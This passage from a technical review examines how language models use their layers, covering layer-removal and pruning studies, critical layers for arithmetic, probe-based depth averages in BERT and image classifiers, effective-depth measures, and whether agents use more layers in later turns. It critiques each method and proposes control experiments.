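The other big difference is whether the model can write out its reasoning. When it can, a harder problem may need more steps without any single step being harder. An example from Nepal and colleagues fits this. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. With layer 23 disabled, the model still planned the solution correctly and worked out 0.4 pages per minute, but wrote that 120 / 0.4 is 2,400 instead of 300. That layer seems to matter for calculations within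 a step. The model may need it 50 times for a contest problem and three times for a simple one, always at the same depth.

This would explain the flat results on MATH and GSM8K, whose solutions are worked out in text, but not the flat result on MQuAKE, where the answers are short. Shortcuts and questions the model got wrong are more likely explanations there.

Reasoning in internal vectors instead of words doesn't guarantee a longer chain either. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, a model that feeds six internal vectors back to itself before it answers. On arithmetic chains of four or more hops, probes could no longer read most of the intermediate values, and the vectors mainly represented the value just before the answer. The other values might be present in a form the probes can't read, or the model may have found a way to answer without computing them.

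### Layers used and layers needed

A model runs all its layers on every problem, so the number it uses can differ from the number it needs. To measure the number needed, Li, Li and Zhou searched, for each question, for a sequence of the model's own layers that gives the right answer. The sequence could skip or repeat layers. For 71.9% of the questions that the models already answered correctly, the search found a working sequence with fewer layer runs than the normal pass. Accuracy rose as the search allowed more layer runs. In most models, harder questions more often needed a sequence other than the normal one.

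This appears to be the best evidence that difficulty and depth go together, since easy questions can be answered with fewer layers and hard ones benefit from more. But the search is given the right answer and tries sequences of layers until one produces it. At the hardest level, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 1.3% to 41.8%. Some of the successful sequences probably compute the answer, while others may disrupt the model and produce the right number by chance. Allowing more layers also gives the search more sequences to try, which makes a chance match more likely. Running the same search with a plausible wrong answer as the target would show how much of the gain is luck.

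### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A flat depth score could mean that the model doesn't adapt to harder problems, or that the measure can't detect how it adapts. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the measure on a model already known to use deeper layers for harder problems. The four-hop models of Yao and colleagues are a good choice, because they resolve longer chains in successively deeper layers. If the depth score and the measures of Hu, Zhou and Zhang rise with the number of hops in those models, a flat result in Llama is meaningful evidence that Llama doesn't adapt. If they stay flat there too, the earlier null results are very weak evidence of that.

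Hard questions also need a better control than easy ones. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only when the information retrieved in one layer changes the search in the next. A fair comparison would therefore hold the amount of information fixed and vary only how much the steps depend on each other. One question might ask for the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer's friend. The matching question might ask whether three named people share a teacher, which also requires three facts of the same kind, but the model can look them up independently. Both questions would have one-token answers and similar lengths, and the researchers would keep only questions that the model answers correctly and with similar confidence.

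They could then replace each intermediate result with one from another question, layer by layer and at every token, and record where the swap changes the answer to the one that matches the new intermediate result. The possible explanations predict different outcomes:

| What the model does | Effect of swapping intermediate results | Effect of a longer chain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses more layers for longer chains | The answer changes to match | Later steps take effect in later layers, or the first step starts earlier |
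| Works through every chain in a fixed range of layers | The answer changes to match | The range stays the same, and accuracy falls when the chain no longer fits |
| Uses a shortcut | The answer stays the same | No consistent change |

If the swaps show a wider range for longer chains while the depth score on the same runs stays flat, the model adapts and the score does not detect it. If neither changes, and the score did rise in Yao and colleagues' models, the better explanation is that the model does not adapt.

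The chains would have to be long enough to make a difference visible. Combining ten family relations in pairs takes only three more rounds than combining two, so a fivefold increase in length might add just a few layers. Chains of facts are better because the model can't look up Robert's teacher until it has identified Robert.

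## What is lost when layers are removed?

Researchers can also find out what a layer contributes by removing it and testing which abilities the model loses. Many of these studies aim to make models cheaper to run, but their results have provided evidence both that late layers do very little and that they are where reasoning happens.

### Scoring and removing layers

Depth pruning means permanently removing whole layers, and the first problem is deciding which ones. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by Block Influence (BI), which compares the vector going into a layer with the vector coming out:

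BI(l) = 1 − average of [h(l) · h(l+1)] / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and the average is over all tokens in a sample of ordinary text. Men and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring layers and join the rest without retraining the model.

Suppose a token's vector is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 3), giving (10, 3). The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.96, so the score, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.04. This is a typical value, since *FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosines above 0.9 for most intermediate layers. If the layer adds (10, 0) instead, the vector doubles in length but keeps its direction. The score is then 0, even though every later update makes up a smaller share of the total. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer depends on a small change of direction. It is still a rough guide to which layers matter, because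 Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores tended to do more harm.

They removed about a quarter of the parameters from two Llama 2 models:

| Test | Llama 2 7B, before and after | Llama 2 13B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 45.4, 44.0 | 55.0, 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 71.6, 74.7 | 82.4, 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3, 53.0 | 74.8, 66.6 |
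| XSum (summarising news articles) | 19.4, 0.7 | 23.5, 17.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives the pruned 13B model's MMLU score as 52.2.)

After pruning, the smaller model lost almost all of its ability to summarise. The larger model kept most of that ability but dropped 20 points on BoolQ, where the smaller one improved. Summarising a news article takes little step-by-step reasoning, so a drop in performance after pruning doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost reasoning ability.

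### Knowledge survives and mathematics doesn't

Much of the debate starts from *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), in which Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues remove a block of consecutive layers, choosing the block whose input and output point in the most similar directions. They can then "heal" the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

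On MMLU, the healed models stayed close to their original accuracy until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the score for guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The best blocks to remove were mostly in the later part of the stack, though they usually excluded the final layer. A simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the last, worked about as well after healing but quickly ruined the model without it.

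Gromov and colleagues infer that the removed layers don't store the knowledge needed to answer MMLU questions. Healing, which is further training after the layers are removed, makes the evidence for this less direct, because the remaining layers could have relearned that knowledge. But when the team chose which block of layers to remove by similarity, healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly, so relearning probably doesn't explain the result.

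By contrast, any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on HellaSwag, which the paper also counts as a reasoning test. The paper suggests that deeper layers may matter less for knowledge than for more complicated computation.

### Which layers mathematics depends on

Removing a block can't show which of its layers mattered, but disabling one layer at a time, as Nepal and colleagues did, can. The worst losses on mathematics were 60% to 80% of the original accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. (The first layers are a special case, since the models couldn't write coherent text without them.)

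Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, also removed one layer at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a stored value by its key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B had several critical layers spread through the stack, and removing the most important one lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

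| Model | Critical layers for mathematics | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | 23 | 0.82 | Nepal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 15 and 18 | 0.47 and 0.56 | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 6, 23 and 35 | 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97 | Song and colleagues |

Both studies appear to number layers from 0, which would raise each depth by about 0.03.

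Song and colleagues describe the critical layers in Qwen3-8B as middle to deep, but one of them, layer 6, is in the first fifth of the stack. They say in their abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but in their tests of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the shallow and middle layers mattered most, both in the base model and in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The critical layers Nepal and colleagues found in Llama are also near the middle. Layer 35 of Qwen3-8B is the only critical layer clearly within the range that the deep-thinking ratio counts as deep, although layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B is at the edge of it.

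In these tests, removing layers harmed mathematics more than recall. The results don't support a general rule that the layers whose removal does the most harm are late ones.

### What the scoring method hides

The tests of mathematics and knowledge also differ in how the model must answer. Likelihood scoring, a common method, compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model writes nothing. In generation scoring, the model has to write out an answer.

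Song and colleagues tested the effect of removing layers on the same MMLU questions, using both likelihood scoring and generation. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter with likelihood scoring, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance with generation. They take this as a sign that reasoning and long-range coherence need all the layers. But because the questions were the same, the extra losses could come from anything involved in writing an answer, including keeping to the requested format.

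This weakens their comparison between tasks, because they used likelihood scoring for key-value lookup and generation for GSM8K. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, using likelihood scoring. Removing a layer lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 points at most, with losses from the early layers into the middle ones. However, MathQA without written working may test little multi-step reasoning. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) found that models scored 21 to 40 points higher on a four-option version when allowed to reason in writing.

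Multiple-choice scores can also fail to show severe damage. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-8B, each with nine layers removed. For one version they removed the layers that mattered least for predicting web text, and for the other they removed those that mattered least for preferring the right answers to commonsense questions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average perplexity on three text collections | Average accuracy on six question sets |
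|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen by text prediction | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen by commonsense answers | 54,071 | 53.3% |

A perplexity of 54,071 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 54,000 tokens. Such a model could hardly write a sentence, yet it scored only 1.4 points below the other pruned version and well above the 37.5% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also tried six other ways of searching for layers with the same commonsense questions. One gave the same perplexity, but the other five gave much lower values, between 61 and 1,944. Still, a pruned model can do reasonably well on multiple choice after losing most of its ability to produce text.

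Grading can also bias the comparison between trivia and mathematics. Nepal and colleagues accepted a trivia response if the right name appeared anywhere in it, but a mathematics response had to give the right final answer, so one error could make an otherwise good solution count as wrong.

### Small errors over a long answer

Length alone could make mathematics look fragile. Suppose that removing a layer gives each token a 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of T tokens survives is

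survival = (1 − 0.005)^T

If removing layers gave each token an independent 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a one-token answer would remain correct 99.5% of the time and a ten-token answer about 95% of the time, but a 200-token solution would remain correct only about 37% of the time. Mathematics scores would therefore fall sharply while trivia scores barely changed, because mathematics solutions are longer, even if no layer were specialised for reasoning.

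The same arithmetic can make one layer look uniquely important because of a difference of less than one percentage point in the per-token error rate. If removing one layer causes fatal errors at 0.1% of tokens and removing its neighbour causes them at 0.8%, the first removal ruins 18% of 200-token solutions and the second ruins 80%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Neither assumption is quite true. One misread number can cause several further errors, a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, and some changes, such as replacing "so" with "therefore", do no harm. The example only shows how large the effect of length could be.

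Some evidence suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues also had pruned versions of Llama 2 70B write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed layers, much as it did without written reasoning. If every extra token carried a serious risk, accuracy should have fallen sooner with these longer answers. But the unpruned model scored only about 43% with written reasoning, compared with 69% without it, so its final answers may not have depended much on what it wrote. A wrong step also does less damage when the model only has to choose among four options.

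The sample answers collected by Nepal and colleagues are more suggestive. Without layer 15, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote fluently and correctly planned how to solve the problem about reading 120 pages. It worked out that 120 × 4 is 480, but gave 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Qwen's mistakes without layer 23 were also in division. This looks more like damage to calculation than a small risk of error spread evenly over all tokens. However, one published example per model is very weak evidence, and wrong tokens are easiest to notice in numbers.

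Researchers could reduce the effect of solution length by giving the damaged model a correct solution up to just before a calculation and checking only the next number. They could then compare its errors on these numbers with its errors on names or other words that the intact model predicts equally well. If the errors were concentrated in the numbers, it would be much more plausible that the removed layers have a specialised role in calculation.

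### Removing one layer changes what the others do

Taking out a layer never removes just that layer's update. Normally, layer l reads h(l) and adds its update, f(l), to it. If layer l − 1 is missing, layer l has to work from the vector before it:

h(l+1) = h(l−1) + f(l)[h(l−1)]

Layer l now receives a kind of input it didn't see in training, and its altered output affects every layer above it. Gromov and colleagues point out that removing an early layer should therefore do more harm than removing a late one. An early layer seems important partly because many layers depend on its output, and a late layer may look redundant partly because few do.

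The effects also don't add up. If Δ(S) is the increase in loss after removing a set of layers S, then, as Kim and colleagues note, in general

Δ(A and B) ≠ Δ(A) + Δ(B)

Removing two layers together can do more or less harm than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose two layers both raise the score for "Paris". The model may still answer correctly when either layer is removed but fail when both are, so testing them one at a time would make both look useless. Alternatively, layer 20 might write a result that only layer 25 reads. Removing either layer eliminates the result's effect, and removing both may do little further harm, so adding the two separate losses would count the same ability twice.

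Studies disagree about how removing layers affects performance on HellaSwag. Song and colleagues found that removing any single middle or late layer of Llama 3.1 8B made a negligible difference, while Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy fell with any amount of pruning in Llama 2 70B. This may be because the effect of removing several layers together differs from the sum of their individual effects. Perhaps the model can spare one late layer but not several. The studies also used different models, so this explanation needs testing with both methods on one model.

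Which layers count as redundant depends on how researchers test for redundancy. Kim and colleagues scored layers in three models with about 8 billion parameters, using the same two criteria as in the Qwen3-8B example. The removable layers formed mostly continuous runs in the middle and later parts of the stack when scored on web text prediction, but were more scattered when scored on commonsense questions.

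This is good evidence against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a layer. However, Kim and colleagues changed the text and the scoring criterion together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. They also used one random seed and no dedicated mathematics test. The criterion affected which layers they removed and the resulting perplexity much more than it affected accuracy on the question sets, where the search method mattered about as much as the criterion.

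Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found a similar problem when comparing ways to identify redundant layers. One method, which measured how similar the layers' representations were, selected layer 7 of Qwen3-8B as the best one to remove, but removing it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Another method, which swapped pairs of layers and measured how much the output probabilities changed, selected layer 17, and removing that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5%. Both layers are in the first half of the stack, so the least harmful layer to remove isn't always a late one.

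### Freezing late layers

Some researchers have tried to locate reasoning without removing layers. In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on false arithmetic. One rule added 5 to every sum, so that 4 + 6 became 15. The training used only bare calculations, but many of the models also applied the new rules to word problems.

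To see where this happened, the researchers froze some of the 32 layers of a Phi-3 model, so those layers still ran but their weights couldn't change during training. When they froze early layers, performance fell on both bare calculations and word problems, and the gap between the two never exceeded 15%. When they froze late layers, the model still learned the false calculations but increasingly failed to apply them to word problems, and the gap reached 80% "by layer 27". The researchers conclude that specific layers, especially deep ones, are responsible for applying rules and reasoning.

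The result fits a narrower explanation. If only early layers can change, the model may learn to treat the written form "4 + 6 =" as a special case. A word problem doesn't contain that form, so the unchanged later layers would still do ordinary addition. If later layers can change, training can alter a step that both kinds of problem share. This supports the idea that the processing of bare sums and word problems converges somewhere in the later layers. But it shows only where the model can learn a new rule that applies to both, and the original calculation could still involve many other layers.

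The layer numbers also make "deep" hard to interpret. Judging by the paper's labels, the 80% gap seems to come from freezing the last 27 layers, which leaves only the first five free to change. If so, the experiment shows that changing only the first five layers isn't enough, and the layers that matter could be any of the other 27.

Song and colleagues took the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and, one layer at a time, replaced the matrix that produces the attention output with the one from the original model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 6 points when they replaced it in early and middle layers, while replacing it in later layers made less difference. At least for this matrix, the gains from reasoning training don't seem to be concentrated in the later layers.

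### Comparing fast and slow answers

Yang and colleagues looked for reasoning by comparing two kinds of prompt. They told the model to give only the letter of its answer in the "fast" prompt, and to work through the question at length in the "slow" prompt. They then measured how similar each layer's vectors were under the two prompts, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the pattern of similarities among tokens in one run with that in the other, and equals 1 when the patterns match.

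In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, similarity stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers retrieve knowledge and the higher layers carry out reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the two prompts require different outputs. Late layers prepare outputs, so similarity could fall there even if neither answer required reasoning.

The choice of tokens weakens the conclusion further. To keep the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues measured similarity only on the question's tokens, which were identical in both runs. They left out the written reasoning that follows, which is what they mean by slow thinking. Identical tokens have identical embeddings, so the similarity starts at 1 and can only stay there or fall. Any influence from the instructions has to enter through attention and may then build up from layer to layer.

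A better control would compare two prompts that both ask for an immediate answer but in different forms, such as a letter and a full sentence. If the late layers differed just as much, the original result would have little to do with reasoning.

Nepal and colleagues offer similar evidence for their critical layers. They grouped each layer's token vectors into clusters and compared the result with the clusters at the first layer. On mathematics, the clusters changed most around the critical layers, while on trivia they changed little. They call this analysis exploratory, and it used one long prompt for each subject. The mathematics prompt mixed words, numbers and symbols, so its tokens had more ways to regroup than those in the trivia prompt.

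### Neither "removable" nor "fragile" describes a function

Layers can be easy or hard to remove because of factors unrelated to reasoning. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attention heads which focus mainly on the marker at the start of a text are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them has little effect on performance. A deep layer with many such heads could look redundant on average even if its other parts were important for a few tokens.

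When Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only the layer's feed-forward part raised perplexity to 12.4, while removing only its attention left it at 7.7. They suggest that this feed-forward part effectively belongs to the output step. If they are right, removing the layer hurts the model because the model needs it to turn a result into a word, regardless of which layers produced that result.

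The same explanation might apply to layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, which is also the model's last layer, but attention matters much more there. Song and colleagues found that removing certain single attention heads from that layer cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Those heads might copy a number the model has already worked out or help to calculate it, and removing them would lower accuracy in either case. Researchers would need to replace the heads' inputs with values from another problem to see whether the model copies a finished number or calculates a new one.

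## What a single number for depth can support

Skipping, patching and pruning give a separate result for every layer, which makes it hard to compare models and tasks. Researchers therefore often condense the results into one number, as the deep-thinking ratio condenses settling depths. They have done this since at least 2019, and the problems with the early attempts still affect the newer ones.

### A centre of gravity for BERT

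Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied a Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They wanted to know where its 24 layers represent different kinds of linguistic information, from parts of speech to coreference (which person "she" refers to, for example). For each task, they trained a probe that reads a weighted mix of all the layers. The weights s(0) to s(24) add up to one, and the centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

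centre of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + 24·s(24)

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If access to layer l raises the score by Δ(l), then

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

This has the same form as the depth score of Csordás and colleagues, with gains in probe accuracy in place of a layer's importance.

Tenney and colleagues report the same broad order on both measures. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. This seems to support the idea that later layers handle more abstract information.

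But the two measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model can guess many cases early from shallow clues, and only the difficult ones need later layers.

An average also hides how the work is distributed. In a four-layer model, very different patterns have the same mean:

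| Share of importance | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the two ends | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| In the middle | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Everywhere | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |

Removing layer 4 would presumably do serious damage in the first case and none in the second. BERT came close to the third case on two semantic tasks, where the weights were nearly uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 always give a centre of gravity of 12, even though nothing in particular happens at layer 12.

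Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claimed order statistically. The expected layer correlated strongly with the textbook order of the tasks (0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319). Gains were also spread more evenly for the more semantic tasks, and this correlation was nearly as strong (0.869 in absolute value). The results fit an alternative in which semantic information is spread across more layers but does not come later. Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give only an order, and the step from layer 1 to layer 2 may differ in size from the step from 23 to 24.

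Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured how much information each layer adds to the one before. They compared two pairs of syntactic tasks and found the expected order in only one pair.

### The mix of examples can reverse the order

The average also depends on which examples go into it. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, looked at context length, meaning how far apart the words are that a task requires the model to consider. Suppose that two tasks have these average layers (the numbers are invented):

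| | Short examples | Long examples | Mix in the test set | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 6 | 10% short, 90% long | 5.6 |
| Task B | 3 | 7 | 90% short, 10% long | 3.4 |

Task A comes earlier at both lengths but later overall, because its test set has more long examples. Slobodkin and colleagues found that BERT could show this reversal. Grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of lengths, but a higher one when long dependency examples were compared with short entity examples. By varying the mix of lengths, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

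### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a measure similar to settling depth, called prediction depth. At each layer of an image classifier, they found the 30 training images whose vectors were closest to the test image's vector, and took the most common class among them as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the first layer from which onward every prediction matches the network's final answer. This method avoids a problem with the logit lens, which reads middle layers through an output step that doesn't fit them.

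Across four image collections, predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct, and separately trained networks agreed on them more often. Networks also tended to learn those images earlier in training. Late settling was therefore associated with errors, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in written reasoning.

The same images can also have a greater prediction depth without being any harder. When Baldock and colleagues trained one network with a different optimiser and a loss function that doesn't reward confidence, the gap between its top two scores shrank by five orders of magnitude, and the training images separated into classes only in the last layers.

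Even within one network, predictions settled late for different reasons. Baldock and colleagues compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when they held it out:

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | What the images are like | Example among the birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Easy | A small garden bird |
| Early | Late | Look like another class | A bird against a blue sky, mistaken for an aeroplane |
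| Late | Early | Ambiguous without the label | An ostrich |
| Late | Late | Ambiguous even with the label | An unclear photograph |

The network settled early on an answer for the bird that looked like an aeroplane, and it was nearly always wrong about images of this kind. With the ostrich and similar images, the later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. For the 100 most extreme cases, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. The researchers needed the correct labels to find those images, so the method can't be used as it is to improve a classifier. But the result shows that an image can have the same depth whether it is hard to make out or later layers overturn a correct early answer.

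### An effective depth that stays near 2

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, September 2026) uses "effective depth" to mean the number of clearly different states the residual stream passes through, whereas Hu, Zhou and Zhang use it to mean a switching point.

The measure starts by comparing layers with CKA, the similarity score that Yang and colleagues used for fast and slow answers. Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 web passages through each model and averaged the vectors over each passage, so CKA here compares which passages resemble one another at two layers. If ρ(k) is the average CKA of layers that are k apart, then

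effective depth = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)], summed over k from 1 to L − 1

Effective depth equals one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If all layers match perfectly, the average is 1 and so is the effective depth. If no two layers have anything in common, only the self-pairings add to the average, so for a model with L layers the average is 1/L and the effective depth is L.

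The residual stream prevents a normal model from getting anywhere near L. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the others. After layer 2 the stream contains two updates, and after layer 4 it contains those two plus two more. Half of what is in the stream at layer 4 was already there at layer 2, and their CKA is 2/4. In general, the CKA of layers i and j is i/j when i is the earlier one. For a model with four layers, this gives:

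| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Layer 2** | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Layer 3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Layer 4** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The sixteen entries add up to 10, so the average is 0.625 and the effective depth is 1.6. For L layers, the same calculation gives

reference value = 2L / (L + 1)

With 32 layers, that is about 1.94, or 6% of the total. Every layer in such a model has added something new, so the 6% does not mean that the other 94% of layers are wasted. The ratio is small because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, and the ratio falls whenever a model gets deeper.

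A comparison with the reference value is more informative. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below it, by between 21% and 44%. These six show the range of families:

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41% below |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% below |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% below |
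| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% below |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 18% above |

Gemma 3 12B seems to be an exception because of how the measure averages over tokens. Some models give the first token of a text a very long vector, which can distort the average for the whole passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector reaches about 310 times the normal length. Leaving out the first token moved Llama from 24% to 41% below the reference and brought Gemma below it too. Scaling every token's vector to the same length instead put all sixteen models below the reference.

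### What the gap does and doesn't mean

Gahtan and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They recalculated the reference using each model's real update sizes and starting vector, and all sixteen models still scored below it. When they also included how similar the updates were, the reference dropped below the real score in every model. Most of the gap therefore comes from layers that write similar updates.

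High CKA similarity between two layers' updates doesn't necessarily mean the layers are redundant, because CKA ignores the updates' direction. For example, one layer might mark a passage as French, and a later one might use that mark to favour French words. Both updates would separate French passages from the rest, so CKA would count them as similar even though the second builds on the first. Averaging over whole passages would also hide a computation that happens at only a few tokens.

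With random weights, Llama 3.1 8B scores about 1.1 and Qwen3.5 27B about 1.4, close to their trained scores of 1.5 and 1.3. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score in this range can't be evidence for or against reasoning.

A higher score isn't necessarily better either. Gahtan and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare and shrank the residual stream at each step, so less of the earlier content carried over. Mild shrinking didn't change the score. Stronger shrinking raised effective depth from 9% of the layers to 12% or 27%, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs.

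Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to total layers tended to score higher on MMLU (a correlation of −0.90). But the larger models in that family also tend to have more layers, which automatically lowers the ratio. The pattern across families was mixed. Gahtan and colleagues say that the measure isn't a score for capability or a guide to pruning.

### Do agents use more layers as a task goes on?

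Most studies of depth use single questions. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, argue that these questions are too simple to need all of a model's layers. They studied agents, which work through a task over several turns by reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result.

The researchers took their starting problems from existing collections on in-depth research, software engineering and questions about tables. A Minimax model wrote complete sequences of thoughts, actions and tool results, and the researchers ran these texts through several models.

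Cui and Luo's main test adapts the layer-skipping test of Csordás and colleagues. Cui and Luo skip a layer from some position in the text onwards, measure how much each later layer's update changes, and keep the largest effect over all positions.

Their detailed example is a coding task in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which has 48 layers. In the first turn, strong effects were sparse and mostly local. By the fourth turn, they had spread across most of the layers. A second test measured only the effects on future tokens. In turn 1, the middle and late layers had little influence on those predictions, as in studies of single questions. In turn 4, layers 10 to about 45 had much more influence.

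Cui and Luo found the same shift in two separate subsets of the tasks. It also appeared whether Minimax or Qwen3 processed the text that Minimax had written. The shift is therefore unlikely to be explained by an unusual example or a model's familiarity with its own style.

Text length, however, might explain why the effects seem to spread in later turns. Each turn makes the text longer, so there are more positions where a strong effect could occur. Suppose each position has a 1% chance of showing a strong effect between two particular layers, however hard the task is. The chance of finding at least one is 39% with 50 positions and over 99% with 500. If the researchers tested more positions in later turns, the effects would seem to spread even if the model processed each token just as before.

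Their checks varied the examples and the model, but didn't separate the effect of a harder task from that of a longer text. A further test could put several thousand tokens of unrelated text before the first turn's question and test the same number of positions each time. If the effects still spread only in the real later turns, the case for deeper processing would be much stronger.

Cui and Luo also compared the direction of the updates in turns 1 and 5 in two Qwen3 models. The cosine between an update and the residual stream changed sign from layer to layer more often in turn 5, which they interpret as repeated correction. But counting sign changes ignores their size, so a cosine that moves from 0.02 to −0.02 counts as much as one that moves from 0.3 to −0.3.

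### One model, two effective depths

Cui and Luo measured effective depth with three rules very similar to those in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* The table lists relative depths for research, code and tables, in that order.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Logit lens, KL divergence | Logit lens, top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 |
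| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.40, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.28, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.85, 0.89 |
| Minimax-M2 | 0.26, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the cosine rule gives an effective depth of 0.40 to 0.42, and the lens rules give 0.92 to 0.98. A researcher using only one kind of rule could therefore report either that the model underuses its depth or that it needs nearly all of it, depending on which they chose.

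Cui and Luo accept both results. They think the model forms the general direction of its answer early and needs the deep layers to stabilise the output. They may be right, but the middle layers might already contain a prediction that the logit lens fails to detect. Minimax-M2 doesn't meet the overlap rule until layer 62, its last, where the readout is the model's own output. A lens that failed at every earlier layer would give the same result.

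The table can't show whether agents think deeper, because it doesn't separate early turns from late ones or include ordinary questions for the same models. A similar gap appears without agents. On single questions, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B had an effective depth of 0.69 to 0.73 by the cosine rule and 0.91 to 0.97 by the lens rules.

A conclusion about tasks can depend heavily on the rule used to measure depth. In GLM-4.5-Air, effective depth rises from layer 13 for research to layer 34 for code by the cosine rule, but only from layer 31 to layer 32 by KL divergence. Cui and Luo suggest that code makes more use of the model's specialised experts, and say that testing this would require looking at which experts the model selects. A simpler possibility is that the cosine stays near zero over many layers. The rule uses the last sustained change from negative to positive, so a small dip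 could then move the result by 20 layers.

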